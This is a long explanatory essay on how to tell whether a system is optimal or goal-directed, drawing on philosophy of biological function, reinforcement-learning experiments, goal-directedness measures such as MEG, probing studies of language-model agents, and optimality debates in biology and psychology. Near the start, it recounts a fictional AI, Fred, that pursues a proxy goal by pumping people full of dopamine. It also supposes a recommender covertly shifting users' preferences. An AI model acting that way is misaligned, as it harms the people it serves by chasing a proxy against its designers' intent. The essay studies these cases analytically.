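An intention is the closest thing to a written criterion, and a system can fail to meet it. The manufacturer meant the thermostat to pass on whatever temperature the householder chose. A thermostat jammed at 20 degrees is therefore broken, even in a week when the householder happens to want 20 degrees.

*Three Levels of Motivation*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, uses a fictional AI called Fred to separate a designer's intention from what a system does. Fred's designer wants it to maximise human utility but finds this too hard to define, so programs it to maximise happiness instead. Fred learns that happiness correlates with high levels of certain brain chemicals, infers that dopamine causes happiness, and starts pumping people full of dopamine. The post places the designer's motivation entirely in the designer's mind, so human utility is still Fred's purpose.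 Criticising Fred's behaviour requires that criterion, but predicting what Fred will do next requires attention to dopamine.

This proposal applies to the chess network but not to a heart, which nobody made. The programmers want the network to be a good practice partner, but they have not decided whether it should sometimes let a beginner win, or whether many pleasant games make up for a few humiliating ones. Until they decide, several criteria fit their intention and rank the possible networks differently.

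### What selection favoured

In 1616 the physician William Harvey described pumping blood around the body as the chief function of the heart, as *Teleological Notions in Biology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, records. Biologists still talk this way, and philosophers have tried to explain how something that nobody designed can have a function. *Functional explanation* sets out an influential analysis by Larry Wright (1973). An item has the function $F$ if:

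1. the item is there because it does $F$, and
2. $F$ is a consequence of the item's being there.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Hearts are there because they pump, so pumping is their function and the noise is a side effect. "Because" here refers to the pumping of earlier hearts, since a heart's pumping today cannot have caused that heart to form years ago. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which inherited similar hearts.

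Wright's conditions count too many effects as functions. Suppose a pebble props up a rock in a stream, and the current would wash the pebble away without the rock. The pebble is there because it props up the rock, yet hardly anyone would call this its function. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid the problem by making selection explicit. For Millikan, an item has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items and an effect they had helps explain why the copy exists. For Neander, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The pebble is not a copy of earlier pebbles that propped up rocks. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because stopping does not change its ancestry.

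Critics object that Harvey wrote more than two centuries before Darwin, so he cannot have meant anything about natural selection. Neander answers that she is analysing what biologists mean now, and that scientific concepts change. Millikan says that her theory is about what functions are, which need not match what speakers have in mind, just as people could talk about water before anyone knew its chemistry. A rival account, which *Rethinking Biological Functions* traces to Cummins (1975), drops history and counts any causal role that a part plays in a complex system as a function. The function then depends on what the observer wants to explain. A doctor who explains how a stethoscope helps in diagnosis could give the heart's thumping noise a function too.

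*Rethinking Biological Functions* notes that the selection theory can also rest on forms of selection other than evolution. Training a network looks like one such form. The chess network has its present parameters because they reduced its prediction errors, so on this view its function is to predict club players' moves, regardless of what product the programmers hoped to sell. Training fits the theory only loosely, since it usually adjusts one network repeatedly rather than breeding from a population of networks.

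On this view, two physically identical thermostats can have different functions. Manufacturers keep making the model because working ones follow the dial, so a jammed one is normally faulty. But suppose a landlord tries several thermostats in a rented flat and keeps one that is jammed at 20 degrees because the tenants cannot turn the heating up. It is now there because it holds the room at 20 degrees, so that is its function.

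Knowing something's function is still not enough to specify a success criterion. For example, knowing that the heart's function is to pump blood does not determine whether pumping eight litres a minute at rest is better than pumping five. Biologists can rank hearts by their effect on survival and reproduction, but animals do not usually decide how to act by calculating how many descendants they will have.

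### The criterion behind selection and the one in use

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated agents for which these two criteria are separate by design. A fitness function $F$ scores an agent's whole life. The agent itself learns from a reward function $r$, which is fixed from birth, as a taste for sugar might be. Singh and colleagues then searched for the reward function that leads to the highest average fitness:

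$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\, \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[F(h)\right].$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn from some range of environments, and $h$ is the life history produced when an agent with reward $r$ learns in $E$. The obvious candidate for $r$ rewards the agent for exactly what adds to its fitness. The search includes this fitness-based reward, so the best reward does at least as well, and the experiments measure how much better it does.

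In one of them, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats. The bird cannot see a worm until it reaches the worm's square. It plans its route with a model it learns from experience. The model is built on the false assumption that the current observation contains everything relevant, so the bird expects food where it has found food before.

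The candidate rewards combined a component for having just eaten with a component for novelty. The novelty component is $1 - 1/c$ for an action that the bird last took $c$ steps ago in the same state, which gives 0 for an immediate repeat and 0.9 after ten steps. The table gives averages over 200 simulated environments.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
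| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that received rewards only for eating got stuck and ate about one worm in its life. The best reward made it search the corridors systematically. Under that reward, an action last taken ten steps ago gives the bird about 0.89, six times as much as being fed. An observer who recovered this reward perfectly would conclude that the bird values novelty much more than eating worms. This correctly describes the reward it learns from, but the bird has that reward only because it leads to more worms.

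The other experiment shows the same separation over a longer delay. An agent on a larger grid can open two boxes, but food appears in them only during the second half of its 20,000-step life. Of the 54,000 reward functions Singh and colleagues tried, the best one reduced the penalty for hunger from 0.05 to 0.01 while a box was half open. The agent therefore played with empty boxes for the first half of its life, and had already learned to reach and open them when the food arrived. With the best fitness-based reward, it mostly stayed near one box. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time, but did not stop to eat.

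The difference between reward and fitness makes up for the agents' limitations. Singh and colleagues say that with enough time, stable surroundings and a suitable learning algorithm, a simple fitness-based reward would lead to fitness-maximising behaviour. Potential-based shaping could not have freed the bird, because it leaves optimal policies unchanged, and the bird was trapped by the policy that was optimal under its faulty model. The agents also discount later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, while fitness counts every meal equally.

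Calling the best reward "optimal" is clear here because it gives that agent higher average fitness than the other rewards in the search. The bird's behaviour may not be the best possible by fitness, since a bird with a better model might eat more. These small simulations use rewards that the experimenters built from hand-picked features, so they do not establish how large the gap is in animals, but they do show that selection history can fail to identify the criterion a system works with. In the chess network, the training signal takes the place of fitness, and nobody installed a separate reward for it to use during play.

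### The criterion that predicts best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett judged claims about a system's goals by how well they predict its behaviour. On his account, people can predict a system from physics (the physical stance), from how it is supposed to work (the design stance), or by treating it as having beliefs and desires and expecting it to do what would make sense given them (the intentional stance). Few people could predict a strong chess program's next move from its circuits, but a good player can often do so by looking for the best move. On Dennett's view, this success justifies saying that the program is trying to win.

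Prediction alone would let fitted criteria back in, since a criterion that copies every observed action fits every observation. *Three Levels of Motivation* proposes judging candidates by predictive power and subtracting marks for complexity, but leaves predictive power undefined. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a similar idea into a calculation:

1. List possible devices, each of which is a rule for producing outputs from inputs without any goal. Combine their predictions into a weighted average, $M_d$.
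2. List possible agents, each of which has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it, with occasional random errors. Combine these into another weighted average, $M_g$, giving simpler utility functions more weight.
3. Before observing anything, give "agent" and "device" a probability of ½ each.
4. After observing a history $h$, use Bayes' theorem, in which the two halves cancel:

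$$P(\text{agent} \mid h) = \frac{M_g(h)}{M_g(h) + M_d(h)}.$$

Suppose a moth in a forked tube turns towards a lamp ten times out of ten, with the lamp sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The possible agents are a light-seeker and a dark-seeker, equally weighted, and each makes the turn it prefers 90% of the time. The possible devices are "always left", "always right" and "turn at random", also equally weighted. Only the random device could have produced this history, with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the moth is an agent with a probability of 99.8%. A fourth possible device is a reflex that turns the moth towards whichever eye receives more light. This reflex predicts every turn, and including it with equal weight lowers the probability that the moth is an agent to 41%. These probabilities come from comparing the listed agents with the listed devices, so they are only as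 reliable as the two lists.

For the jammed thermostat, "always send 20" is short and perfectly accurate, so a goal could hardly improve on it. A goal is more useful for describing the heart. "It is trying to supply the muscles with oxygen" correctly predicts that the heart speeds up when its owner runs. But a transplanted heart, which at first has no nerve connections, speeds up late, after hormones reach it through the blood. A physiologist would predict this delay from the mechanism, but someone relying on the heart's supposed goal would not.

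### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues use prediction to measure how far a system is goal-directed, on a continuous scale. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer calculates its score as follows:

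1. Draw a causal model, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. Here the cheese's position affects the mouse's move, and both affect whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose the variable that might be a decision (the move) and a utility function that might explain it (+1 for getting the cheese, −1 for missing it).
3. For every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This covers every degree of competence and assumes nothing else about the mouse. In ordinary decision problems, these are the soft-optimal policies $\pi_\tau$ at different temperatures, including negative temperatures for a mouse that avoids cheese.
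4. Find the one that predicts the real mouse best, and subtract the score of a random guess.

For a single decision $a$ with $n$ options in situation $s$, the result is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\tau}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\tau(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

The best model of this mouse also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, at a temperature of about 1.44. The model's average log probability is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. A random guess gives $\log \tfrac12 = -0.69$, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores $0 + 0.69 = 0.69$, and one that moves at random scores 0.

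These numbers measure evidence. If the reliable mouse finds the cheese ten times in a row, it has done something that a perfect cheese-seeker is 1,024 times as likely to do as a random mouse. The other mouse typically succeeds eight times in ten, which an 80% cheese-seeker is only about seven times as likely to do as a random mouse.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure has several properties that such a measure should have. Multiplying all utilities by the same nonzero number, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. Under an older method that fixes the temperature, doubling the utilities would make the reliable mouse look more goal-directed. A completely random policy always scores 0. The highest possible score is the sum of $\log n$ over all decisions, and a policy reaches it if it is the only optimal one. A system scores 0 for any utility function that its decisions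 cannot affect.

Another theorem covers decisions that affect a later outcome only through some intermediate variables. In that case, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome, provided the observer considers every utility function over each. For example, if a system can influence next week only through tomorrow's state, and it appears directed at next week, it must also appear directed at tomorrow. Observers can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting for distant results.

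### When the observer does not know the utility function

An observer often suspects that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way. The observer then specifies a class of utility functions, and the system's goal-directedness score is the highest that any function in the class achieves. If the only outcome is whether a mouse gets the cheese, three functions are enough, one for preferring cheese, one for preferring no cheese, and one for indifference. Adding functions to the class can raise the score but never lower it. If utility may depend on the system's own actions, a rich enough class gives every deterministic policy the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards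 the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

They avoid the problem by letting utility depend on states of the world but not on actions, although they note that penalising complex functions would be another solution. They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal in the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes the agent one square further up 30% of the time. In one experiment they enlarged the goal, and in another they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. They calculated each score twice, once with the environment's reward and once with a utility function that a neural network fitted to the behaviour.

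| Policy | Environment's own reward | Fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence of a purpose, because more policies reach it. The scores for the environment's own reward mostly fall as the goal grows, apart from a small rise at four squares. The fitted scores stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower utility function that rewards only those squares explains it well. For the smallest goal, the fitted score is below the score for the environment's own reward because the fitting procedure can miss the best utility function,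 so the fitted scores are lower bounds.

The row for 10% random actions shows how much the score can depend on the class of utility functions. The same policy scores 2.4 when measured against the reward the experimenters had in mind and 26.1 against one that a program constructed from the behaviour. Part of the difference may come from how MEG models mistakes. A soft-optimal agent seldom makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas a random move beside a cliff can lose a great deal.

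MEG handles the jammed thermostat less well than the comparison with devices does. Suppose the thermostat always sends 20, out of 11 possible targets from 15 to 25 degrees, and the boiler always heats the room to the target it receives. If utility depends on the room's temperature, a preference for exactly 20 makes sending 20 the only optimal policy, and the thermostat gets the highest possible score, $\log 11 = 2.40$. If utility depends on matching the householder's request and all 11 requests are equally common, it scores 0. The first score is high because MEG compares goals only with random behaviour, and always sending the same target is as far from random as possible.

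An intervention would expose the difference. If the boiler started to overheat every room by two degrees, a thermostat directed at a room temperature of 20 would send 18, while the jammed one would still send 20. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the circumstances where it was observed, and they leave extending it to interventions for later work. The chess network raises a similar problem. The description "it copies club players" predicts its blunders and "it tries to win" does not, but either description could fail in positions unlike those it trained on.

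### Looking for the criterion inside

Behaviour can match a goal by accident, so one test is whether the system contains anything that represents outcomes and compares them. The bird's reward passes this test because Singh and colleagues wrote it into the program and the bird plans with it. A heart does not seem to pass, because the brainstem, not the heart, compares blood pressure with a normal level and adjusts the heartbeat.

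Optimal behaviour does not require such a comparison. *Three Levels of Motivation* describes Tiffany, a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses from a list of rules giving the right move for every position. The program never refers to winning, so it is optimal by its designer's criterion without having one of its own. The post adds that any agent with an explicit goal behaves exactly like some possible agent that only looks up its next action, although the list would be impractically long for something as complicated as a person.

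Finding a goal inside a trained network is harder than finding a line of code. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained probes, which are separate classifiers, to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But their result shows only that those probes could not identify the task from raw weights. An observer who ran the networks on a few examples could probably have told the tasks apart.

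They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse may learn to look for something yellow, and in its surroundings the yellow things are always cheese. An astronaut bound for the Evening Star may learn from an astronomer that she is on her way to Venus. A complete description of what is inside the mouse or the astronaut would leave out something about where each is going.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids measured 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from fully open to mazes. They used ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid, for a total of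 3,000 runs.

The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in full mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. With two equally short paths, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its behaviour partly follows a criterion that nobody gave it for this task.

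They then trained probes on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Given the activations and the coordinates of a square, a probe predicts what the square contains. The better type of probe was right for about 70% of squares. Even on the largest grids, it located the model and the goal to within two squares on average. Arghal and colleagues call the resulting picture of the grid a cognitive map and treat it as the model's beliefs about its surroundings.

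A sensible move can look wrong when it is based on a mistaken belief. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, and Arghal and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the model's failures to inaccurate maps rather than to a lack of goal-directedness. This interpretation is reasonable, but the figures support it only modestly. Two of the four directions are often optimal on an open grid, so a wrong move can match an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also generally predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues say this may be because they reduced a blurred estimate of each position to a single square.

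Another probe predicted the next ten moves from the activations all at once. The probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had written out any reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about later moves.

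None of this establishes that the model uses the map to choose its moves. To test that, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal stood elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Single-layer changes at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The prompt also stated the goal, so the experiment can show whether a model works towards a criterion that someone gave it. Finding an unstated one would be harder because the researchers would not know what to train the probes to detect.

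### Whether the verdict depends on the observer

Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer has to choose a reference frame before describing any system as an agent. The frame includes a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones, a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables that determines whether the system is the source of its own actions, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

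The boundary matters for the jammed thermostat. The unit on the wall compares nothing, but an observer who draws the boundary around both the thermostat and the boiler's controller finds a system that measures the room's temperature, compares it with 20 degrees and corrects the difference. Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

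Rajcic and Søgaard go further and claim that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score such as MEG measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their examples involve goals that are out of reach. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so the mouse's behaviour does not show whether it wants cheese. A stone in the mouse's place cannot move at all, so its "random" behaviour is the same as its optimal behaviour.

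Neither example refutes MEG, which gives 0 in both cases because nothing the mouse or the stone does affects the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this, but reply that 0 is also the highest score anything could get without cheese, so all behaviours tie. On MacDermott and colleagues' own interpretation, the tie means there is no evidence either way. This is the right answer for the stone, but it seems wrong for a hungry mouse that sniffs at every corner of an empty larder. An observer could get a higher score for that mouse by measuring whether it visits places that smell of cheese, but would first have to think of measuring this.

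Other cases are harder to settle. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, the mouse's score depends on whether the observer counts the two routes as one outcome or two. A mouse that eats a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just the protein. When two mice race for the same piece, each one's best move depends on the other's, so a causal model of a single decision-maker no longer describes the situation. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of possible decisions.

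These examples show that a verdict needs a frame, but not that every frame is equally good. A train's speed also depends on what one measures it against. A signaller who wants to know when the train will reach a level crossing has a good reason to measure its speed against the track, and once he has chosen that frame, his answer can be wrong. Similarly, a heating engineer draws the boundary around the thermostat because that is the part she can replace.

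Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle for identifying goals arbitrary, but they also suggest that observers might select frames by how well they predict or explain. If this works, some frames are better than others. A critic may answer that predictive usefulness varies with the observer, since a being that could calculate the path of every particle would never need to mention goals. Dennett replies that such a being would still miss something real. It could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he places an order without noticing that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

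The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has comparable rules for goals. The rules for speed let two observers check whether they really disagree. Abel and colleagues leave even an exact definition of a reference frame to later work. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. They recommend observing systems in realistic simulations with several agents, where researchers can look for features such as persistence without first specifying a goal.

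An observer can make a frame less arbitrary, as with a fitted criterion, by fixing the variables and the class of utility functions first and then testing them on new behaviour. For instance, the observer could rearrange the walls and see whether the mouse still reaches the cheese.

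## How biology and psychology use claims of optimality

Biologists and psychologists have to choose the criterion for optimal behaviour themselves, and critics in both sciences say they choose it too freely. Researchers have argued for decades about how to avoid fitting the criterion to the behaviour they want to explain.

### What an optimality model tests in biology

A biologist who builds an optimality model lists the strategies an animal could follow, picks a criterion for ranking them, and states the constraints, such as how much the animal can carry. She then calculates the best strategy and compares it with what the animal does. Ideally the criterion is fitness, but *Optimality Explanations* notes that most models use something easier to measure, such as average energy intake. These models usually assume that natural selection moves a population towards the best strategy on the list,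 and that other influences, such as chance changes in how common a trait is, do not outweigh selection.

Zach (1979), in *Shell Dropping*, studied crows on the west coast of Canada that break whelks, a kind of sea snail, by dropping them on rocks. A higher drop is more likely to break the shell but takes more climbing. Zach dropped whelks from different heights himself and found that a shell's chance of breaking did not depend on how often it had already fallen. If that chance is $p(h)$ at height $h$, a crow needs $1/p(h)$ drops on average, so its total climb is

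$$\frac{h}{p(h)}.$$

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a whelk has a 1 in 12 chance of breaking on each drop from 2 metres, 1 in 4 from 5 metres and 3 in 10 from 8 metres. A crow would then climb an average total of 24, 20 and about 27 metres to break one. For real whelks, Zach found that the total was smallest for drops from about 5 metres, and the crows' own drops averaged 5.2 metres. The crows also picked almost only large whelks. Zach estimated that a large whelk gave a crow about 2.0 kilocalories for 0.55 kilocalories of effort.

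The match supports Zach's view that the crow mainly needs to limit how far it climbs. It is weaker evidence that crows save energy rather than time. A crow that saved time would drop whelks from somewhat higher, because each extra drop also means landing to fetch the whelk. A biologist would have to time the fetching to know how much higher.

### When one model replaces another

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) argues that when one adaptive explanation of a trait fails, biologists replace it with another and do not consider that the trait may have no adaptive explanation. Spandrels are the tapering spaces that appear whenever a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. The mosaics in the spandrels of San Marco fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the spaces for them.

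A biologist could have defended other drop heights as optimal for Zach's crows in the same way. If the crows had dropped whelks from 10 metres, she could have said that they were hurrying to eat before a gull arrived, and if from 3 metres, that higher drops scatter the meat.

Defenders of optimality models reply that biologists assume for the sake of the model that the animal does as well as it can, and are not testing whether selection produces optimal animals. Biologists hold the criterion fixed and use any mismatch between the model's prediction and the animal's behaviour to look for a constraint they have missed. For example, a biologist who suspects that high drops scatter the meat can drop whelks from 3 and 5 metres and weigh what is left. If both heights leave the same amount, the suspicion is wrong.

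This is a good reply when biologists hold the criterion fixed, but sometimes they change it. Honeybees often fly home with their crop, the stomach in which they carry nectar, only partly full. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees Maximize Efficiency by Not Filling Their Crop*, found that the bees' loads did not fit a criterion of net energy gained per minute, but fitted one of energy gained per unit of energy spent much better. The new criterion is plausible, but justifying it takes evidence other than its fit to those loads, for example that bees which spend energy faster die sooner.

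*Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) defends optimality models by separating them from adaptationism, roughly the view that selection is the dominant influence on traits. A biologist can calculate what selection alone would favour and still think that other influences shaped the trait. She may then be able to estimate how strong those influences were from the difference between the predicted trait and the observed one. But if she allows any unmeasured influence to explain any difference, no behaviour could count against her model.

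### One choice, two explanations

Psychologists who study perception face the same problem with more unknowns. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, set out the usual calculation. A person receives an internal response $x$, such as a blurred impression, and has to choose an action $a$ without knowing the true state $s$. The likelihood $l(s \mid x)$ measures how probable that impression would be in each state. The prior $p(s)$ is the probability of each state before looking, and the loss $L(s,a)$ is the cost of each action in each state. The optimal decision rule minimises expected loss:

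$$\delta(x) = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{s} l(s \mid x)\, p(s)\, L(s,a).$$

Suppose a walker at dusk sees something long and thin on the path that is either a stick or a snake. She can jump back or step over it. In this light, a glance is right 80% of the time. The object looks like a stick, but she jumps back anyway. The table gives two combinations of prior and loss that make jumping back optimal. In both, the loss is zero for stepping over a stick or jumping back from a snake.

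| | Fears there are many snakes | Fears the bite |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a snake | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cost of stepping on a snake | 1 | 9 |
| Cost of jumping back from a stick | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted loss from jumping | $0.8 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.08$ | $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.40$ |
| Weighted loss from stepping over | $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.18$ | $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 9 = 0.90$ |

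Jumping has the lower loss in both columns, by the same ratio. The formula multiplies the prior by the loss, so a psychologist who raises one and lowers the other in proportion gets the same choices. More glances would not help distinguish the two combinations, because both give the same choice after every possible glance.

### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, describes how far this freedom goes. Fix a loss function and work out each decision rule's average loss in each state. A rule is dominated if another rule has no higher average loss in any state and a lower one in at least one. The undominated rules are therefore the Pareto optimal ones when each state counts as a separate criterion. If there are finitely many states, actions and possible observations, and choosing between rules at random is allowed, every undominated rule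 is optimal for some prior. With infinitely many states, and under further technical conditions, each undominated rule is either optimal for some prior or a limit of rules that are.

With two states, a drawing makes the reason clear:

1. Mark each rule as a point whose coordinates are its average losses in the two states.
2. Tossing a coin, fair or biased, between two rules gives a point on the straight line between them. The points therefore fill a shape with no dents.
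3. A rule that is not dominated lies on the lower left edge of this shape.
4. A ruler laid against the edge at that point has the whole shape on one side. The slope of the ruler gives the relative weights of the two states, which are the prior.

Hutter's theorem about environments runs in the opposite direction, from maximising a weighted average to being Pareto optimal.

For the walker, suppose that both kinds of mistake cost 1.

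| Rule | Average loss if it is a stick | Average loss if it is a snake | Prior probabilities of a snake that make it optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the glance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always jump | 1 | 0 | 0.8 or more |
| Never jump | 0 | 1 | 0.2 or less |
| Do the opposite of what the glance suggests | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |

The last rule is worse than trusting the glance in both states, so no prior can make it optimal. Rahnev and Denison leave out this exception when they write that every decision rule is optimal under some prior. The exception does little to help anyone refute a claim of optimality, because it depends on holding the loss fixed. If a psychologist may also assume that the walker prefers being wrong, the last rule becomes optimal too.

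### The dispute over Bayesian models

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, apply Gould and Lewontin's criticism to psychologists who explain thought and perception by this kind of calculation. They argue that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and utilities in many arbitrary ways to fit their data. Had the data been different, the modellers would have built a different Bayesian model and again concluded that the mind is close to optimal. Bowers and Davis also complain that researchers rarely compare these models with simpler ones. Any theory on which people are reasonably good at a task will predict much the same behaviour, so a good fit alone is no reason to prefer the optimal model.

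Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, agree that optimal behaviour is undefined until someone specifies the problem, and they use this point to defend Bayesian models. Because the problem determines the optimal solution, they argue, a Bayesian model amounts to a hypothesis about which problem people are solving, and that hypothesis can be wrong. The model explains behaviour much as aerodynamics explains bird flight without describing the muscles, and it does not imply that the brain carries out the calculation.

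Griffiths and colleagues argue that evidence can refute a single Bayesian model but not the general Bayesian approach. They say the same of the germ theory of disease, whose success depends on how useful its particular explanations prove to be. They also deny that Bayesian models are unusually flexible. In many network models of reading, for instance, modellers make a word's starting activation depend on the logarithm of its frequency because that fits the data. A Bayesian modeller at least has to state such assumptions.

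In a reply, Bowers and Davis (2012) argue that even a model's success is poor evidence for its priors and likelihoods, because another set would probably fit the data equally well. The walker's two columns support this argument. Griffiths and colleagues can answer that every science has rival explanations. But the claim that people are solving one particular problem requires evidence that they aren't solving a different problem with the same solution.

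Research on speed perception shows how psychologists can get such evidence. Slow objects seem to move even more slowly when they have low contrast. A popular explanation is that most things in the world are still or slow, so the visual system has a prior for slow speeds and relies on it more when the evidence is poor. On this account, the illusion is the optimal use of weak evidence. Rahnev and Denison describe tests of this prior by other researchers, who found that fast objects at low contrast can look faster than they are. A prior for slow speeds predicts the opposite. The finding challenges the explanation as a general account, although a narrower version might survive.

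### Whether to stop asking if people are optimal

Rahnev and Denison reviewed eight kinds of perceptual task and found reports of suboptimal decisions in nearly all of them. Averaging across people can hide such decisions, because biases in opposite directions can cancel out. In one experiment they reanalysed, 17 people each completed four sessions of 480 trials, judging whether a pattern tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person significantly favoured one answer.

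These verdicts assume that people adopt the experimenter's priors and costs, and people may not. Someone looking for a faint light may hesitate to report it because a false report feels like lying. People may also want to limit their worst loss, save energy or avoid boredom. Rahnev and Denison point out that this reasoning, taken to its conclusion, would require a cost function that covers our whole evolutionary history, and nobody can write down such a function.

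Judging people only by their own priors, loss functions and evidence is too lenient. A person who closes her eyes and answers at random then counts as optimal, because she makes the best possible use of no evidence. By the complete class theorem, guessing is dominated if she could have looked, but not if the psychologist treats her closed eyes as a fixed constraint. Whether she counts as optimal therefore depends on which alternatives the psychologist thinks she had.

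Whether behaviour is judged optimal can also depend on how difficult the task is. idiolect's *Limits on claims of optimality* (2015) describes an experiment in which Jarvstad and colleagues asked people to reach for targets. Small changes in the targets' size and distance could change whether a person counted as optimal, even when they left an optimal agent's level of performance the same.

Rahnev and Denison propose that psychologists stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build observer models, which specify the likelihood, prior, costs and decision rule and treat all four as equally open to testing. Without these details, a statement that someone is optimal does not predict her next decision. In the commentary *Credo for optimality*, Stocker agrees that the distinction between optimal and suboptimal is ill-defined and not useful for comparing models. But he argues that the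 assumption of optimality helped researchers derive those models, and that they should refine it by adding the brain's specific limits.

Stocker has a point that optimal models help with discovery, because behaviour can be suboptimal in countless ways, while an optimal model gives researchers one definite prediction to start from. Rahnev and Denison do not dispute that comparing people with an optimal observer can be very helpful within a specific model. They object to researchers who consider the project complete once they have decided whether behaviour is optimal.

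*Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025) compares people's visual judgements with those of an optimal observer. Participants judged patterns at seven levels of contrast, and in some conditions one answer was correct more often than the other. An optimal observer would lean towards the more common answer by an amount that depends on how well she sees the patterns. Subtracting each participant's actual lean from the optimal one gave a shortfall that could be compared fairly between people with different eyesight. The shortfall grew as contrast fell, but it was about the same in the autistic and comparison groups. The data were about 14 times as probable under the hypothesis that the groups did not differ as under the hypothesis that they did. This conclusion does not require anyone to be optimal, and nobody in the experiment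 could choose the base rates afterwards.

### Addiction as optimal reasoning from a poor model

In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) apply the complete class theorem to mental illness. They suggest that a person with an addiction may draw the best possible conclusions from a poor model of the world. "Optimal" here describes how the person reasons from their beliefs, not how well their choices turn out.

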